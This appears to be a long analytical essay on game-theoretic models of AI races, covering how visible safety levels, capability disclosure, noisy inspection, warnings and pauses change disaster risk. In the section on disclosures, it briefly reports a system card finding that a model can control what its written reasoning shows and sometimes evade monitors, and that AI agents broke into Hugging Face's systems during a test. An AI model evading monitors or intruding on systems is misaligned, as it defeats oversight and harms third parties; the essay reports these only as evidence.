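The development of the atomic bomb is meant to show the effect of decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries still published important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work. The United States then spent heavily on it and carried out the first test in 1945, although some physicists still worried that the explosion could ignite the atmosphere.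 Decisiveness probably rose in these years, but so did enmity, because the United States entered the war in December 1941. The model predicts that either change would reduce caution.

The history of the atomic bomb also provides evidence on both sides of the argument about information. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing to support the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. But Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

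### When a laggard is the greater danger

The models so far assume that a known small gap is more dangerous than a known large one. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that the opposite can be true when developers can wait and learn. In their model, two states each have one of three levels of technical knowledge, and both always know both levels. Each period, each state either deploys the technology or waits, and it may rise to the next level of knowledge before the next period. A state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or a weaker one that it understands better and that is less likely to cause a disaster. At the highest level of knowledge, the technology is completely safe.

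A laggard that expects to lose may prefer to gamble. Suppose that deploying now gives it a 30% chance of winning, a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a 60% chance of losing. If winning is worth 0, losing −e and a disaster −1, deploying has an expected value of −0.1 − 0.6e, and certain defeat is worth −e. Deploying is then better for the laggard if e is above 0.25. If the laggard catches up, it can deploy an equally powerful version with less risk, and it has a fair chance of winning without gambling.

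Whether a gap or a tie is more dangerous depends on enmity and on how well the laggard's technology works. If enmity is high and the technology works well enough, the laggard gambles, so the race becomes safer when the laggard catches up. If enmity is moderate or the technology is too weak, the laggard waits, and a tie is more dangerous than a gap. If enmity is low enough, nobody deploys before the technology is safe. Stafford and colleagues prove this for certain ranges of the other parameters, and when there are several equilibria they consider only the least dangerous one.

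The result differs from the 2013 model's because Stafford and colleagues assume that knowledge itself makes the technology safer, so helping a laggard catch up also makes the laggard's technology less dangerous. In the 2013 model, a more capable developer can take more precautions and still win, but a given level of precaution makes the technology equally safe whoever develops it. Stafford and colleagues also assume that a laggard can win the race by deploying, however far behind it is.

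In Stafford and colleagues' model, states always know each other's capability levels, so it can't be used to compare openness with secrecy directly. It does suggest that the effects of openness depend on what rivals can do with what they learn. Stafford and colleagues expect hostile states to take fewer risks if openness brings them to the same level. But openness could also make a laggard that was too weak to matter capable enough to gamble.

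### A known gap and the decision to pause

A known gap in capability can also make it harder for rivals to agree to stop. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, two states each choose between pausing, which is completely safe, and racing, which gives the winner's AI a 15% chance of catastrophe. The gap is public, and the chance of winning follows the same logistic curve as in the model with luck. A safe win has a value of 1, and C is the harm from a catastrophe on the same scale.

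Suppose enmity is at its maximum and m = 10. If the two states are level, each prefers to pause if the other does, provided C is at least 1.6. If one state leads by 0.2, the front-runner prefers a joint pause at any C, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard joins only if C is at least 3.6, because racing is its best chance of overtaking. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the front-runner pauses and the laggard races, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". Luck matters more at m = 5, which makes a joint pause easier by lowering the laggard's threshold from 3.6 to 1.6.

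Roussel and colleagues conjecture that a moratorium would be stable in more circumstances if states were unsure how far ahead or behind they were, but they don't model it. A simple extension of their calculation supports this. Suppose one state still leads by 0.2 and m is 10, but neither state knows which of them is ahead. Each now prefers a joint pause as long as C is at least 0.7, because it may well be the leader, which gains little by racing. The threshold is 3.6 when they know which of them leads, and 1.6 when two states know they are level. However, the lower threshold requires each state to be ignorant of its own capability as well as its rival's. States that know their own capability would have some idea of whether they were ahead, and the weaker ones would be more tempted to race.

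## The same race with safety choices visible and capabilities hidden

Suppose that two developers, A and B, race in the 2013 model, but A sets its safety level first and B sees it before choosing its own. Neither developer knows its own capability or the other's, and all the other rules stay the same. No published race model seems to make only this change, so the calculations here are an illustration, not an established result.

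With bitter rivals (e = 1) and a capability range of 1, both developers choose a safety level of 0.5 when safety choices are hidden, and the disaster risk is 50%. Telling the developers their own capabilities, or everybody's, raises the risk to 67%. Letting B see A's safety level, with capabilities still hidden, lowers the risk from 50% to about 12%.

### How careful A and B are

A's best choice depends on how B would reply to it. Suppose A takes full precautions and B chooses a safety level of s. B then has a head start of 1 − s in the race, and A wins only if its capability exceeds B's by more than that. For two random capabilities between 0 and 1, the chance that A's exceeds B's by more than g is (1 − g)²/2. Here g is 1 − s, so A wins with probability s²/2 and B wins with probability 1 − s²/2. A bitter rival gets nothing from losing, so B's expected payoff is

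s(1 − s²/2) = s − s³/2.

This is highest where its slope, 1 − 3s²/2, is zero. B therefore chooses √(2/3), or about 0.816, and wins with probability 2/3. Only a victory for B can now end in disaster, so the risk is 2/3 × 0.184, or about 12.2%.

The next table repeats the calculation for other levels A might choose. The last column gives A's payoff if B cannot see A's choice and stays at 0.5.

| A's safety level | B's best reply | A's chance of winning | Disaster risk | A's payoff | A's payoff if B stays at 0.5 |
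|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.25** | 0.42 | 65% | 69% | 0.163 | 0.180 |
| **0.5** | 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| **0.75** | 0.65 | 41% | 31% | 0.307 | 0.211 |
| **1** | 0.82 | 33% | 12% | 0.333 | 0.125 |

A does best with a safety level of 0.5 if B cannot see it, and with full precautions if B can. With full precautions, A wins less often than at 0.5, but winning is worth twice as much because A's AI is certain to be safe. A developer that cared only about coming first would not accept the lower chance of winning.

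B gains even more than A. B's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.544, while A's rises from 0.25 to 0.333. B does not have to disclose anything, because no one chooses after B.

### Why B becomes more careful

B doesn't exploit A's caution by cutting its own safety further because, when both developers are at 0.5, B would gain as much from a small cut as it would lose. For a cut of 0.01, the gain and the loss are each 0.005.

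Now suppose A raises its safety level to 1 while B stays at 0.5. B would win 87.5% of the time without any further cut, so the same cut loses B 0.00875. The cut also raises B's chance of winning by only half a percentage point, worth 0.0025, because fewer races are close enough for a small cut to matter. Since the loss now exceeds the gain, B does better by raising its safety level to 0.816, where the two balance again.

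Economists call choices like these strategic complements. Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer (1985) developed the idea in *Multimarket Oligopoly*, a study of competition among a few large firms. Firms' choices are strategic complements if more aggressive play by one firm raises what its competitors gain from playing a little more aggressively themselves, and strategic substitutes if it lowers that gain. In the race, cutting safety is the aggressive move. If A cuts safety, B has a stronger reason to cut it too, and if A is more cautious, B has a reason to be more careful.

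When A raises its caution from 0.5 to 1, B matches only part of the increase, going from 0.5 to 0.816. B also partially matches A if capabilities follow a bell curve instead of being equally likely, or if luck affects the result through the S-shaped rule that Emery-Xu and colleagues use. The amounts would differ, but in each case A's extra caution makes B more likely to win anyway, so B has more to lose by taking risks.

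### Other races

The size of the improvement depends on enmity and the capability range.

| Enmity (e) | Capability range (µ) | Both levels, safety hidden | Risk, safety hidden | A's level, visible to B | B's level | Risk, A's level visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 75% | 0.615 | 0.487 | 48% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 1 | 0.816 | 12% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 25% | 1 | 0.903 | 5% |
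| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 50% | 1 | 0.908 | 6% |

In the top row, differences in capability are small, so a modest cut in safety wins most races. If A took full precautions, B would choose a safety level of 0.77 and A would win only 15% of the time. A prefers a level of 0.615, which gives it a 28% chance of winning. When µ is smaller still, both developers remain reckless. At µ = 0.1, making A's safety level visible lowers the risk only from 95% to 90%.

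A prefers to take less than full precautions. If a law made A take full precautions at µ = 0.5, the risk would be 19% instead of 48%. A's expected payoff would be 0.150, less than the 0.170 it could get by choosing freely but more than the 0.125 it gets when safety is hidden. A would therefore rather accept this law than race with its safety hidden, provided B could see A complying.

The second and bottom rows have the same risk when safety choices are hidden, but making those choices visible reduces risk more in the bottom row. Enmity is lower there, so B gets something from a safe victory by A. When A is more careful, B minds losing less and has less reason to overtake, so it matches more of A's caution.

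### The advantage of moving second

Both developers gain from A's disclosure, but each would rather be B. Firms that compete on price have the same problem. *Endogenous Price Leadership* (van Damme and Hurkens, 2001) models two firms that sell similar products, one of which can announce its price first. The first firm sets a higher price than it would if both chose at once. The second firm undercuts it, but still charges more than it otherwise would have. Both make more money than if they had chosen at once, and the second firm usually makes more than the first.

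Van Damme and Hurkens then let each firm decide whether to set its price early or wait. Both firms are tempted to wait, but if both do, they choose simultaneously and lose the benefit of having a leader. A firm therefore does better to set its price early if its rival waits. In the race with e = 1 and µ = 1, two developers that both wait each have an expected payoff of 0.25. Either could raise its own to 0.333 by publishing a safety level of 1 and letting the other reply.

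There are therefore two equilibria in which one developer leads and the other follows, and each developer prefers the one in which it follows. In a third equilibrium, both immediately fix a level of 0.5 and the risk stays at 50%, so the opportunity to disclose early doesn't guarantee that developers will reduce the risk.

For firms that differ in cost, van Damme and Hurkens argue that the more efficient one will lead because it finds waiting riskier. Their argument doesn't identify a leader here, since neither developer knows of any difference between them. An outside body might have to decide who goes first. It could also ask both to take full precautions, which would remove the risk and give each developer 0.5. But B would still be tempted to cut its precautions to 0.816 and raise its payoff to 0.544, so the agreement would need enforcement as well as disclosure.

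### A choice that A cannot take back

A disclosure rule that applies only after a system is finished would have no effect here, because B would already have set its own level and both developers would return to 0.5.

The improvement also depends on A being unable to revise its safety level after seeing B choose 0.816. If it could, A would cut its level to about 0.70, raising its payoff from 0.333 to 0.427. B would then cut to 0.62 and A to 0.57, and both levels would move back towards 0.5. Knowing this, B would have no reason to rely on A's original level.

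Companies can revise their published safety policies in this way. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, describes Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped a commitment to pause development or delay release when the company's safety measures lagged behind its models' capabilities. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral restraint "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rival laboratories kept advancing.

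Whether Kaplan's argument holds in the worked example depends on how B responds to A's precautions. If B stays at 0.5 whatever A does, A halves its own payoff by taking full precautions and lowers the risk only from 50% to 44%. If B responds by becoming more careful, the risk falls to 12% and both developers gain, even though B keeps racing and is still less careful than A. When A isn't sure whether B will respond, choosing 1 is better for A than choosing 0.5 only if the chance of a response is at least 60%.

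A regulator could give rivals time to respond by requiring a waiting period between the announcement of a system and its release, but this may make the system less safe. Qi studies such a rule in a model where two companies choose when to release their systems, and longer development makes a system safer. If development stops at the announcement, the companies announce earlier. They release at the same time as before, or a little later if the wait is long, but the systems are less safe.

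### When one developer's caution replaces the other's

If safety levels were strategic substitutes, B would respond to a more careful A by becoming less careful. A would then have a reason to be visibly less careful, because B would respond by becoming more careful.

Suppose two laboratories, A and B, face a common hazard and are not racing. Each builds a safeguard, and a disaster happens only if both fail. A's safeguard works with probability a and costs a², while B's works with probability b and costs b². Avoiding a disaster is worth 1 to each laboratory. B's safeguard matters only when A's fails, so B's best choice of b is (1 − a)/2, which falls as a rises.

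If A and B choose simultaneously, each picks 1/3, and the risk of disaster is 2/3 × 2/3, or 44%. If B can see A's choice first, A builds no safeguard, leaving B to protect them both. B chooses 1/2, so transparency about safety raises the risk to 50%. A's payoff rises from 0.444 to 0.5 while B's falls from 0.444 to 0.25, so neither wants to move second.

The difference between this example and the race fits a general result from von Stengel's *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games* (2010). In games between two identical players, under fairly broad conditions, the player that moves second does either better than the leader or worse than it would have done if both had chosen simultaneously. B, which moves second, does better than the leader in the race and worse than under simultaneous choice when the laboratories share a hazard.

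In the 2013 model, A's precautions cannot replace B's, because only the winner's AI can cause a disaster and A's safeguards do nothing to make B's AI safer. Real precautions may also protect against a rival's AI. B gets no protection if A hardens its own system against theft, but if A pays for public defences against dangerous AI of any origin, B may decide to take fewer precautions. Bulow and colleagues found that competition on price and competition on quantity can each produce either complements or substitutes, depending on demand. By the same reasoning, predicting how a rival will respond requires knowing whom each precaution protects, not only that developers are choosing "safety".

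### Inspectors who make mistakes

So far B has seen A's safety level perfectly. Bagwell's argument about noisy observation applies to this race too. To keep the example simple, suppose A chooses a safety level of either 1 or 0.5, and B chooses either 0.816 or 0.5. An inspector tells B which level A has chosen, but is wrong one time in ten.

If everyone expects A to choose 1, B dismisses a report of 0.5 as a mistake and chooses 0.816 anyway. A can then raise its payoff from 0.333 to 0.383 by secretly choosing 0.5, so it has a reason to be less careful than everyone expects. In the only pure equilibrium, both choose 0.5 and the risk is 50%.

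In the mixed equilibrium that van Damme and Hurkens favour in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, A takes full precautions 83% of the time. Since A is sometimes careless, B can now learn something from an unfavourable report, though it still has a 36% chance of being wrong. After such a report, B cuts to 0.5 about half the time, which is just enough to remove A's temptation to cheat. The disaster risk is about 19%, compared with 12% under perfect inspection. If the inspector is wrong only one time in a hundred, A takes full precautions 98% of the time and the risk is about 13%.

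Theory alone doesn't settle which equilibrium people would reach. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this with economics students in Berlin, using a market game with the same structure. In each version, 20 first movers and 20 second movers played five rounds, each time against a new opponent. The first movers could make a choice that benefited them only if the second movers took it into account. In Bagwell's pure equilibrium, no first mover makes that choice when the signal is unreliable.

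With a 1% error rate, the number of first movers who committed themselves rose from 13 out of 20 in the first round to 19 in the last. With a 10% error rate, it rose from 7 to 14. By the end, behaviour was much closer to the mixed equilibrium, which predicts commitment rates of 99% and 90%, than to the pure one. But the first round with 10% errors is less encouraging for safety disclosure. The students needed practice before they trusted an unreliable signal, and developers racing to build a very powerful AI might not get any.

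Other theoretical work suggests that small errors need not destroy the value of disclosure. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, allow several leaders and several followers, and prove that, except in special cases, at least one outcome of the game with perfect observation survives approximately when observation is slightly noisy. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, lets the second mover in a contest pay for a more or less precise signal of what the leader has done. The contest has a mixed equilibrium in which commitment keeps its full value. This model may be closer to an AI race than one with a fixed error rate, since a developer can decide how much to spend on finding out what its rivals are doing.

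### Published models with visible commitments

The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues is closest to the worked example, because its competitors respond to a firm's convincing commitment to caution in the same direction as B does. According to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work, such a commitment can leave every firm better off. The paper's abstract is more qualified, listing commitment devices among several policies that can improve welfare "in some environments".

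Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also consider a publicly funded developer that puts safety before speed. UChicago Harris reports that such a project could encourage private competitors to be more careful. The public developer would resemble an A that has to take full precautions whether or not doing so is its best strategy.

In Qi's model, voluntary safety commitments can lead two companies to delay their releases, provided that the commitments are public and each company can detect when the other breaks them. B, by contrast, becomes more careful without needing a promise from A or making one itself, because A's caution has changed B's odds.

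*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) relies on promises too. Before they start, developers can agree to behave safely, which slightly lowers their payoffs, and the agreement takes effect only if all of them join. Some then break it, and others may give up some of their own payoff to punish them. Under most of the safe strategies in this model, a developer is careful only when there is an agreement. Developers using those strategies would not respond to a single developer that simply started being careful, as A does.

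Recent surveys of the field list no model that isolates the visibility of safety. Fudenberg and Koh classify both the model by Armstrong and colleagues and the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues as static games. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) covers later work on compute prices, safety subsidies and hidden capabilities, but its own model keeps each firm's split between safety and capability research constant over time.

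## How safety disclosures reveal capability, and what happens when both are known

In the worked example, B saw A's safety level but learned nothing about A's capability, because A did not know its own capability and so could not base its safety level on it. Real developers usually have some idea of how capable they are. If they set their precautions accordingly, a rival that sees those precautions can infer their capability, so safety transparency also provides capability transparency.

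### Reading capability from safety

When two developers each know only their own capability, x, Armstrong and colleagues find that each chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e), up to the maximum of 1. If the safety level is below 1, anyone who knows this rule can multiply it by 1 + e to find the developer's capability. With bitter rivals (e = 1), a safety level of 0.3 implies a capability of 0.6 and a score of 0.3, which a rival has to beat.

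A developer's safety level reveals its exact capability unless it takes full precautions (a safety level of 1). At e = 1, every developer with a capability of 2 or more chooses full precautions, so if µ = 3, an observer who sees a safety level of 1 learns only that the capability is between 2 and 3. If µ = 1, no developer is capable enough to take full precautions, so every safety level reveals an exact capability.

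Suppose e = 1 and µ = 1, and A's safety level of 0.3 leaks to B before B chooses its own, which A didn't expect. If B's capability is 0.5, it would have chosen 0.25 and lost. Knowing A's level, it can now win by choosing just below 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster from 70% to 80%. If B's capability is 0.9, it would have chosen 0.45 and won. It can now win with a level just below 0.6, which lowers the chance of disaster from 55% to 40%. Averaged over all capabilities, such a leak lowers the disaster risk from 67% to about 63%, because strong developers no longer cut safety to guard against a rival whose safety level they don't know.

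That works only once, because if A expects B to infer its capability from its level, A has a reason to choose a different level. With a capability of 0.6 and an honest level of 0.3, A loses to any B with a capability above 0.3, and its expected payoff is only 0.09. If A cuts its level to 0.29, B infers a capability of 0.58 and aims for a score just above 0.29. A's real score is 0.31, so A wins every time and its expected payoff rises to 0.29.

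B would soon stop trusting the rule. But any other rule that gave each capability its own safety level would have the same weakness, since A could always copy the level of a slightly weaker developer and win for certain. So in any equilibrium of this race where A knows B will see A's safety level, B can learn from that level at most roughly how capable A is.

Bitter rivals gain by looking weaker than they are. When there is less enmity, a developer can gain by looking stronger, because a rival that thinks it is far behind may give up. For example, when e = 0.5, A's capability is still 0.6 and µ is still 1, the usual rule gives A a safety level of 0.4 and, if B reads it correctly, an expected payoff of 0.31. If A instead shows a safety level of 0.67, which the strongest possible developer would choose, B tries to overtake only if its own capability is above 0.67, rather than 0.4. If a B that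 gives up takes full precautions, A's expected payoff rises to 0.53. Unlike the bluff between bitter rivals, which made A less careful, this one makes A more careful.

### Bitter rivals who know everything

If both developers know both capabilities, and one sees the other's safety level before setting its own, this second mover knows the score it must beat without having to infer anything. It therefore knows exactly how much safety it has to give up.

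Suppose the front-runner's capability is 0.6, the laggard's is 0.5, and e = 1, and the front-runner chooses its safety level first. If it takes full precautions, the laggard wins with a safety level just below 0.9. If it chooses a level of 0.5, the laggard wins with one just below 0.4. The front-runner gets nothing in either case, because at e = 1 a team places no value on a rival's safe success. It can win only by choosing a level of 0.1, equal to its lead, since the laggard would then need a level below zero to overtake it.

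The front-runner would have chosen the same safety level even if the laggard could not see it. Making safety visible therefore changes nothing in this race, and at µ = 1 the disaster risk stays at 67%. When capabilities were hidden, making safety visible lowered the risk from 50% to about 12%.

Capability information makes this difference because it removes A's chance of winning by luck. When neither developer knew any capability, A could take full precautions and still win a third of the time, because it might turn out to be much stronger than B. That chance made visible caution worthwhile. When B knows how far it trails, it can cut its precautions by just enough to win, so A's chance of winning at full precautions drops to zero unless its lead is at least 1.

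### Less bitter rivals and the order of moves

If e = 0.5, the front-runner has another option, which is to lose on purpose. With a lead of 0.1 and safety hidden, it wins with a safety level of Δ/e = 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. The front-runner's expected payoff is 0.2 and the laggard's is 0.1. If the front-runner instead visibly takes full precautions, the laggard overtakes it with a safety level of about 0.9, and the chance of disaster falls to about 10%. The laggard's expected payoff rises to about 0.9 and the front-runner's to about 0.45. The front-runner gains because it receives half the value of a safe win by the laggard, and that win is much more likely to be safe than its own would have been.

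In general, a front-runner that defends its lead gets Δ/e, and one that gives it up gets (1 − e)(1 − Δ). Giving up is better when

Δ < e(1 − e)/(1 + e(1 − e)).

The lead has to be smaller than 0.2 at e = 0.5 and smaller than about 0.08 at e = 0.9. At e = 1, no lead is small enough. The original example, with capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 and e = 0.5, falls exactly on the boundary. A gets 0.4 whether it defends its lead or gives it up, but the chance of disaster is 60% if it defends the lead and 20% if it gives it up.

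The outcome is better still if the laggard goes first. Whatever safety level the laggard chooses, the front-runner can be more careful by as much as its lead and still win. The laggard therefore knows that it will lose and can affect only how safe the winner is. With e = 0.5 and a lead of 0.1, the laggard chooses a level of at least 0.9, which lets the front-runner take full precautions and still win. The front-runner gets 1, the laggard gets 0.5, and there is no risk of disaster.

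The next table averages over all capabilities for two races. Their risks are equal when safety is hidden, because those risks depend only on the ratio of µ to e, which is the same in both races.

| | e = 1, µ = 1 | e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability hidden, safety hidden** | 50% | 50% |
| **Capability hidden, one level visible** | 12% | 6% |
| **Capability known, safety hidden** | 67% | 67% |
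| **Capability known, front-runner's level visible** | 67% | 20% |
| **Capability known, laggard's level visible** | between 0% and 67% | 0% |

The bottom row shows a range because the laggard gets nothing whatever it does. It has no reason to help or obstruct the front-runner's safety, so the model doesn't predict what it will choose. If enmity is at all below 1, the laggard prefers full safety.

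The benefit of visible safety depends on enmity, on who moves first and on what the developers know about capability. Making safety visible never raises the risk in these examples, but publishing capabilities can cancel the benefit. At e = 1, two developers that disclose everything face a risk of 67% if the front-runner moves first, compared with 50% if they disclose nothing and don't know even their own capabilities.

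As before, each developer would rather go second. With e = 0.5 and a lead of 0.1, the front-runner gets 0.45 by going first and 1 by going second, while the laggard gets 0.5 by going first and 0.9 by going second. If both wait until it is too late to respond, the front-runner gets 0.2 and the laggard gets 0.1. The laggard gains more from ending that stand-off, because going first raises its payoff by 0.4, compared with 0.25 for the front-runner. This is encouraging because it is safer for the laggard to go first, but the laggard may still choose to wait.

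### The same comparison with luck

Some of these results seem too extreme. A front-runner with even a tiny lead can always win, and a bitter laggard is completely indifferent. Both results follow from the assumption that the higher score always wins, so we should also check the S-shaped rule, where a higher score only makes winning more likely.

Suppose e = 1, both capabilities are known, and decisiveness is 10. If the two developers are equally capable and safety is hidden, each chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If one goes first and the other sees its safety level, they choose 0.59 and 0.46, and the chance of disaster falls to 51%. So visible safety helps bitter rivals who know each other's capabilities, as long as luck plays some part, because the first mover can then be careful and still have some chance of winning.

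If one developer leads by 0.2, the chance of disaster is 76% when safety levels are hidden and 70% when the front-runner goes first, but only about 2% when the laggard does. The laggard takes full precautions, and the front-runner, now comfortably ahead, raises its own safety level to 0.98. The laggard still wins about one time in ten, and because its AI is then completely safe, it does better than it would by skimping on safety in a race with hidden safety levels. The advantage of having the laggard go first therefore doesn't come from the all-or-nothing winning rule.

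Having the laggard go first may be hard to arrange, because disclosure rules for AI tend to focus on the most capable developers, which in this model means the front-runner goes first. A rule that also applied to the laggard, and applied to it earlier, would improve safety more in both versions of the race.

### Disclosures that contain both

AI companies often publish safety and capability information together. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) appeared on August 7, almost four weeks before the company released its model GPT-6 Astra. In it, the company said it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, which ties safeguards to what a model can do. It also announced stricter security controls and a pause in any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them.

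OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a document describing the model's abilities, risks and safeguards, explicitly links the safeguards to a capability. It reports that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can discover new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without human direction. OpenAI strengthened its protections for that reason, and its framework required safeguards even for use inside the company. A rival that had heard only about the safeguards could have guessed the capability.

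A safety disclosure can also reveal that a model is less capable. Anthropic explains that its model Sonnet 5 has safeguards similar to those of the earlier models Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 because it is much less capable at cyber tasks than Anthropic's Mythos 5.

Precautions rise with capability under these frameworks because stronger models are more dangerous, whereas in the 2013 model they rise because a strong developer can be careful and still win. In both cases, rivals can read more precautions as a sign of greater capability. But more safeguards need not mean a higher safety level as the 2013 model defines it, which is the probability that no disaster happens. Astra, for example, has more safeguards than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI reports that it received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of internal coding tasks. The company also found that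 Astra is better at controlling what its written reasoning shows, and that it can sometimes evade the company's monitors when instructed to try. A rival that read the whole card would still struggle to tell whether the overall risk had gone up or down.

Thresholds make the inference somewhat less precise. If a developer applies the same safeguards to every model between two thresholds, an observer learns that a model is in that range but not where in it. Full precautions similarly hid the differences among the strongest developers in the 2013 model. In practice, companies usually publish test results too. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on a public test of turning known security flaws into working attacks.

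The same statement comes closer than most to disclosing a safety level as the race models define it, because it describes caution in terms of lost time. The company had paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the biggest on August 28, so by the time of the statement, on September 1, rivals could no longer respond to the pause in that run. The August 7 announcement came while work was still on hold, so a rival could have used the news to slow down too or to catch up. Neither document shows how rivals responded, and the news about Astra's abilities arrived at the same time, so it would be hard to tell which of the two they were responding to.

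### Silence as a signal

Since a safety disclosure can reveal progress, a developer may prefer to say nothing. In Ding's model, a warning about a verified hazard may lead a rival to speed up. A laboratory that has made a breakthrough has the most to lose from this, so it withholds evidence of the hazard more often.

In Ding's numerical example, 70% of the laboratories that find a hazard are advanced. The rival is willing to accelerate only if it puts the chance of facing an advanced laboratory at 60% or more. If all laboratories published what they found, the rival would accelerate every time. When publication is voluntary, 18% of the advanced laboratories and 28% of the others publish, so exactly 60% of the publishers are advanced. The rival is then indifferent, and accelerates after 61% of warnings. The sender's strategy makes the signal less informative but doesn't remove all its information,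 as with A's misleading safety level.

Rewarding laboratories for publishing warnings can raise the accident risk. In the example, increasing the private value of a report from 4 to 7 leads to more warnings, but the rival now accelerates after every one. The accident risk, which was 0.02 percentage points lower than it would be without warnings, becomes 0.08 points higher. These changes are small, and their size depends on numbers Ding chose for illustration. Without an outside reward, voluntary warnings always lower the accident risk in this model, because a laboratory that shares in the damage from an accident would keep quiet if the rival's acceleration were likely to do more harm than the warning did good.

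Ding's most useful suggestion for keeping the two kinds of information apart is a confidential channel that lets a laboratory alert defenders without its rival finding out. Adding such a channel to the example, even one that reaches fewer defenders, cuts the rival's rate of acceleration after a public warning from 61% to about 8% and makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large. About a third of the advanced laboratories that report a hazard use the confidential channel, while all the others report publicly.

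Confidential disclosure works better for a warning than for a safety level. Defenders can repair vulnerable software whether or not the rival knows about the problem. In the race model, A's caution makes B more careful only if B knows about it, so telling an inspector in confidence would not affect B unless the inspector passed something on. The inspector could certify that A's safety level was above some minimum and keep the rest secret. If weak and strong developers could both meet the minimum, B could infer little about A's capability from the certificate.

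### Warnings that rivals do not believe

In Ding's model the evidence is verified, so the rival never doubts that the hazard is real, but actual rivals do. After Anthropic warned in April 2026 about the abilities of its model Mythos, OpenAI's chief executive accused the company of using fear to promote it, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. The suspicion is not unreasonable in principle, because a developer that calls its model dangerous is also claiming that it is powerful. The developer may benefit from looking powerful, either by discouraging a rival, as in the bluff at e = 0.5, or by impressing customers.

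*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) focuses on this suspicion. A laboratory that shares evidence selectively, to make a warning look more severe, can undermine trust in everything it shares. The paper calls laboratories' failure to act even on compelling warnings a "hysteresis trap", after the tendency of some systems to stay the same when the conditions around them change.

The paper concludes that a warning is most credible when the laboratory receiving it is close to being able to verify the evidence for itself. Such a laboratory is probably not far behind its rival in capability, and when capabilities are known, close races are the most dangerous in the 2013 model. Rivals may therefore find warnings easiest to believe when they have the strongest reasons not to slow down. For example, with e = 0.5 and a lead of 0.5, the front-runner can take full precautions, but the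 laggard may be too far behind to check a warning. With a lead of 0.05, the laggard could probably check it, but the front-runner's safety level would be 0.1.

A laboratory could share safety findings while revealing less about its capabilities if outsiders checked the evidence on a rival's behalf. Evaluators who work inside the laboratories would be well placed to do this. In its August announcement, OpenAI promised to have government agencies and selected AI safety organisations test Astra's capabilities. Such a test would make the warning more credible to a laboratory that could not repeat the experiments itself. It would also confirm how capable Astra was, which could give a bitter rival close behind a reason to speed up.

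## Races over time: seeing whether a rival slows down or stops

In the race models so far, each developer chooses a safety level once, and at most one of them can respond to the other's choice. A real race lasts months or years, so a developer can slow down, watch what its rivals do, and speed up again if they don't slow down too.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why coordination is hard when both sides want it.

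### A stop that the rival sees at once

In their model, two developers advance their technology at the same fixed speed until they stop, and a developer that has stopped cannot start again. Each earns profits throughout, which rise at rate α with its own progress and fall at rate β with its rival's. As long as either developer is still advancing, both face a hazard λ, the chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. Once both have stopped, the danger is over, and they keep earning from what they have built.

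Suppose A has stopped and B has not. If B continues for a short time dt, all its future profits rise by a fraction α dt, but it loses everything with probability λ dt. B therefore continues while λ is below α and stops once λ reaches α.

This also limits the race while both developers are still racing. When λ reaches α, A knows that if it stops, B will see this and stop too, because B has nothing to gain by going on alone. If A continues, its best outcome is that B stops, and even then the extra profit would not be worth the extra risk. In equilibrium, neither developer goes past this point.

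For example, let α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, and suppose the hazard starts at 0.1 and multiplies by about 2.7 per unit of time. It reaches 0.5 after 1.6 time units, when both developers stop. The chance of a disaster by then is 33%, but if nobody ever stopped, disaster would be certain.

The developers would both prefer to stop sooner. When they advance together, each one's profits grow only at α − β = 0.25, so the best joint stopping point comes when the hazard reaches 0.25. That happens after 0.9 time units, when the chance of disaster is 14%. But a developer that stopped there would leave its rival free to carry on profitably until the hazard reached 0.5. Seeing each other's choices therefore limits the race without removing the competition. (With other profit functions the developers may stop one after the other, before the limit, but the last one never stops sooner than a monopolist would.)

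### When news of a stop travels slowly

Now suppose B learns of A's stop only after a random delay. B detects the stop at rate ω, so the average lag is 1/ω. Fudenberg and Koh set the hazard at a constant 1 and the discount rate, r, at 0.1, with α and β as before. The hazard is already above α, so both developers would stop at the start if they saw each other's choices immediately.

With slow detection, A has to compare racing forever with stopping first. All the payoffs below are multiples of A's current profit.

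If both race forever, A's profits grow at a rate of α − β, while discounting and the hazard reduce their value at a rate of r + λ. Racing is therefore worth 1/(r + λ − α + β), or 1.18.

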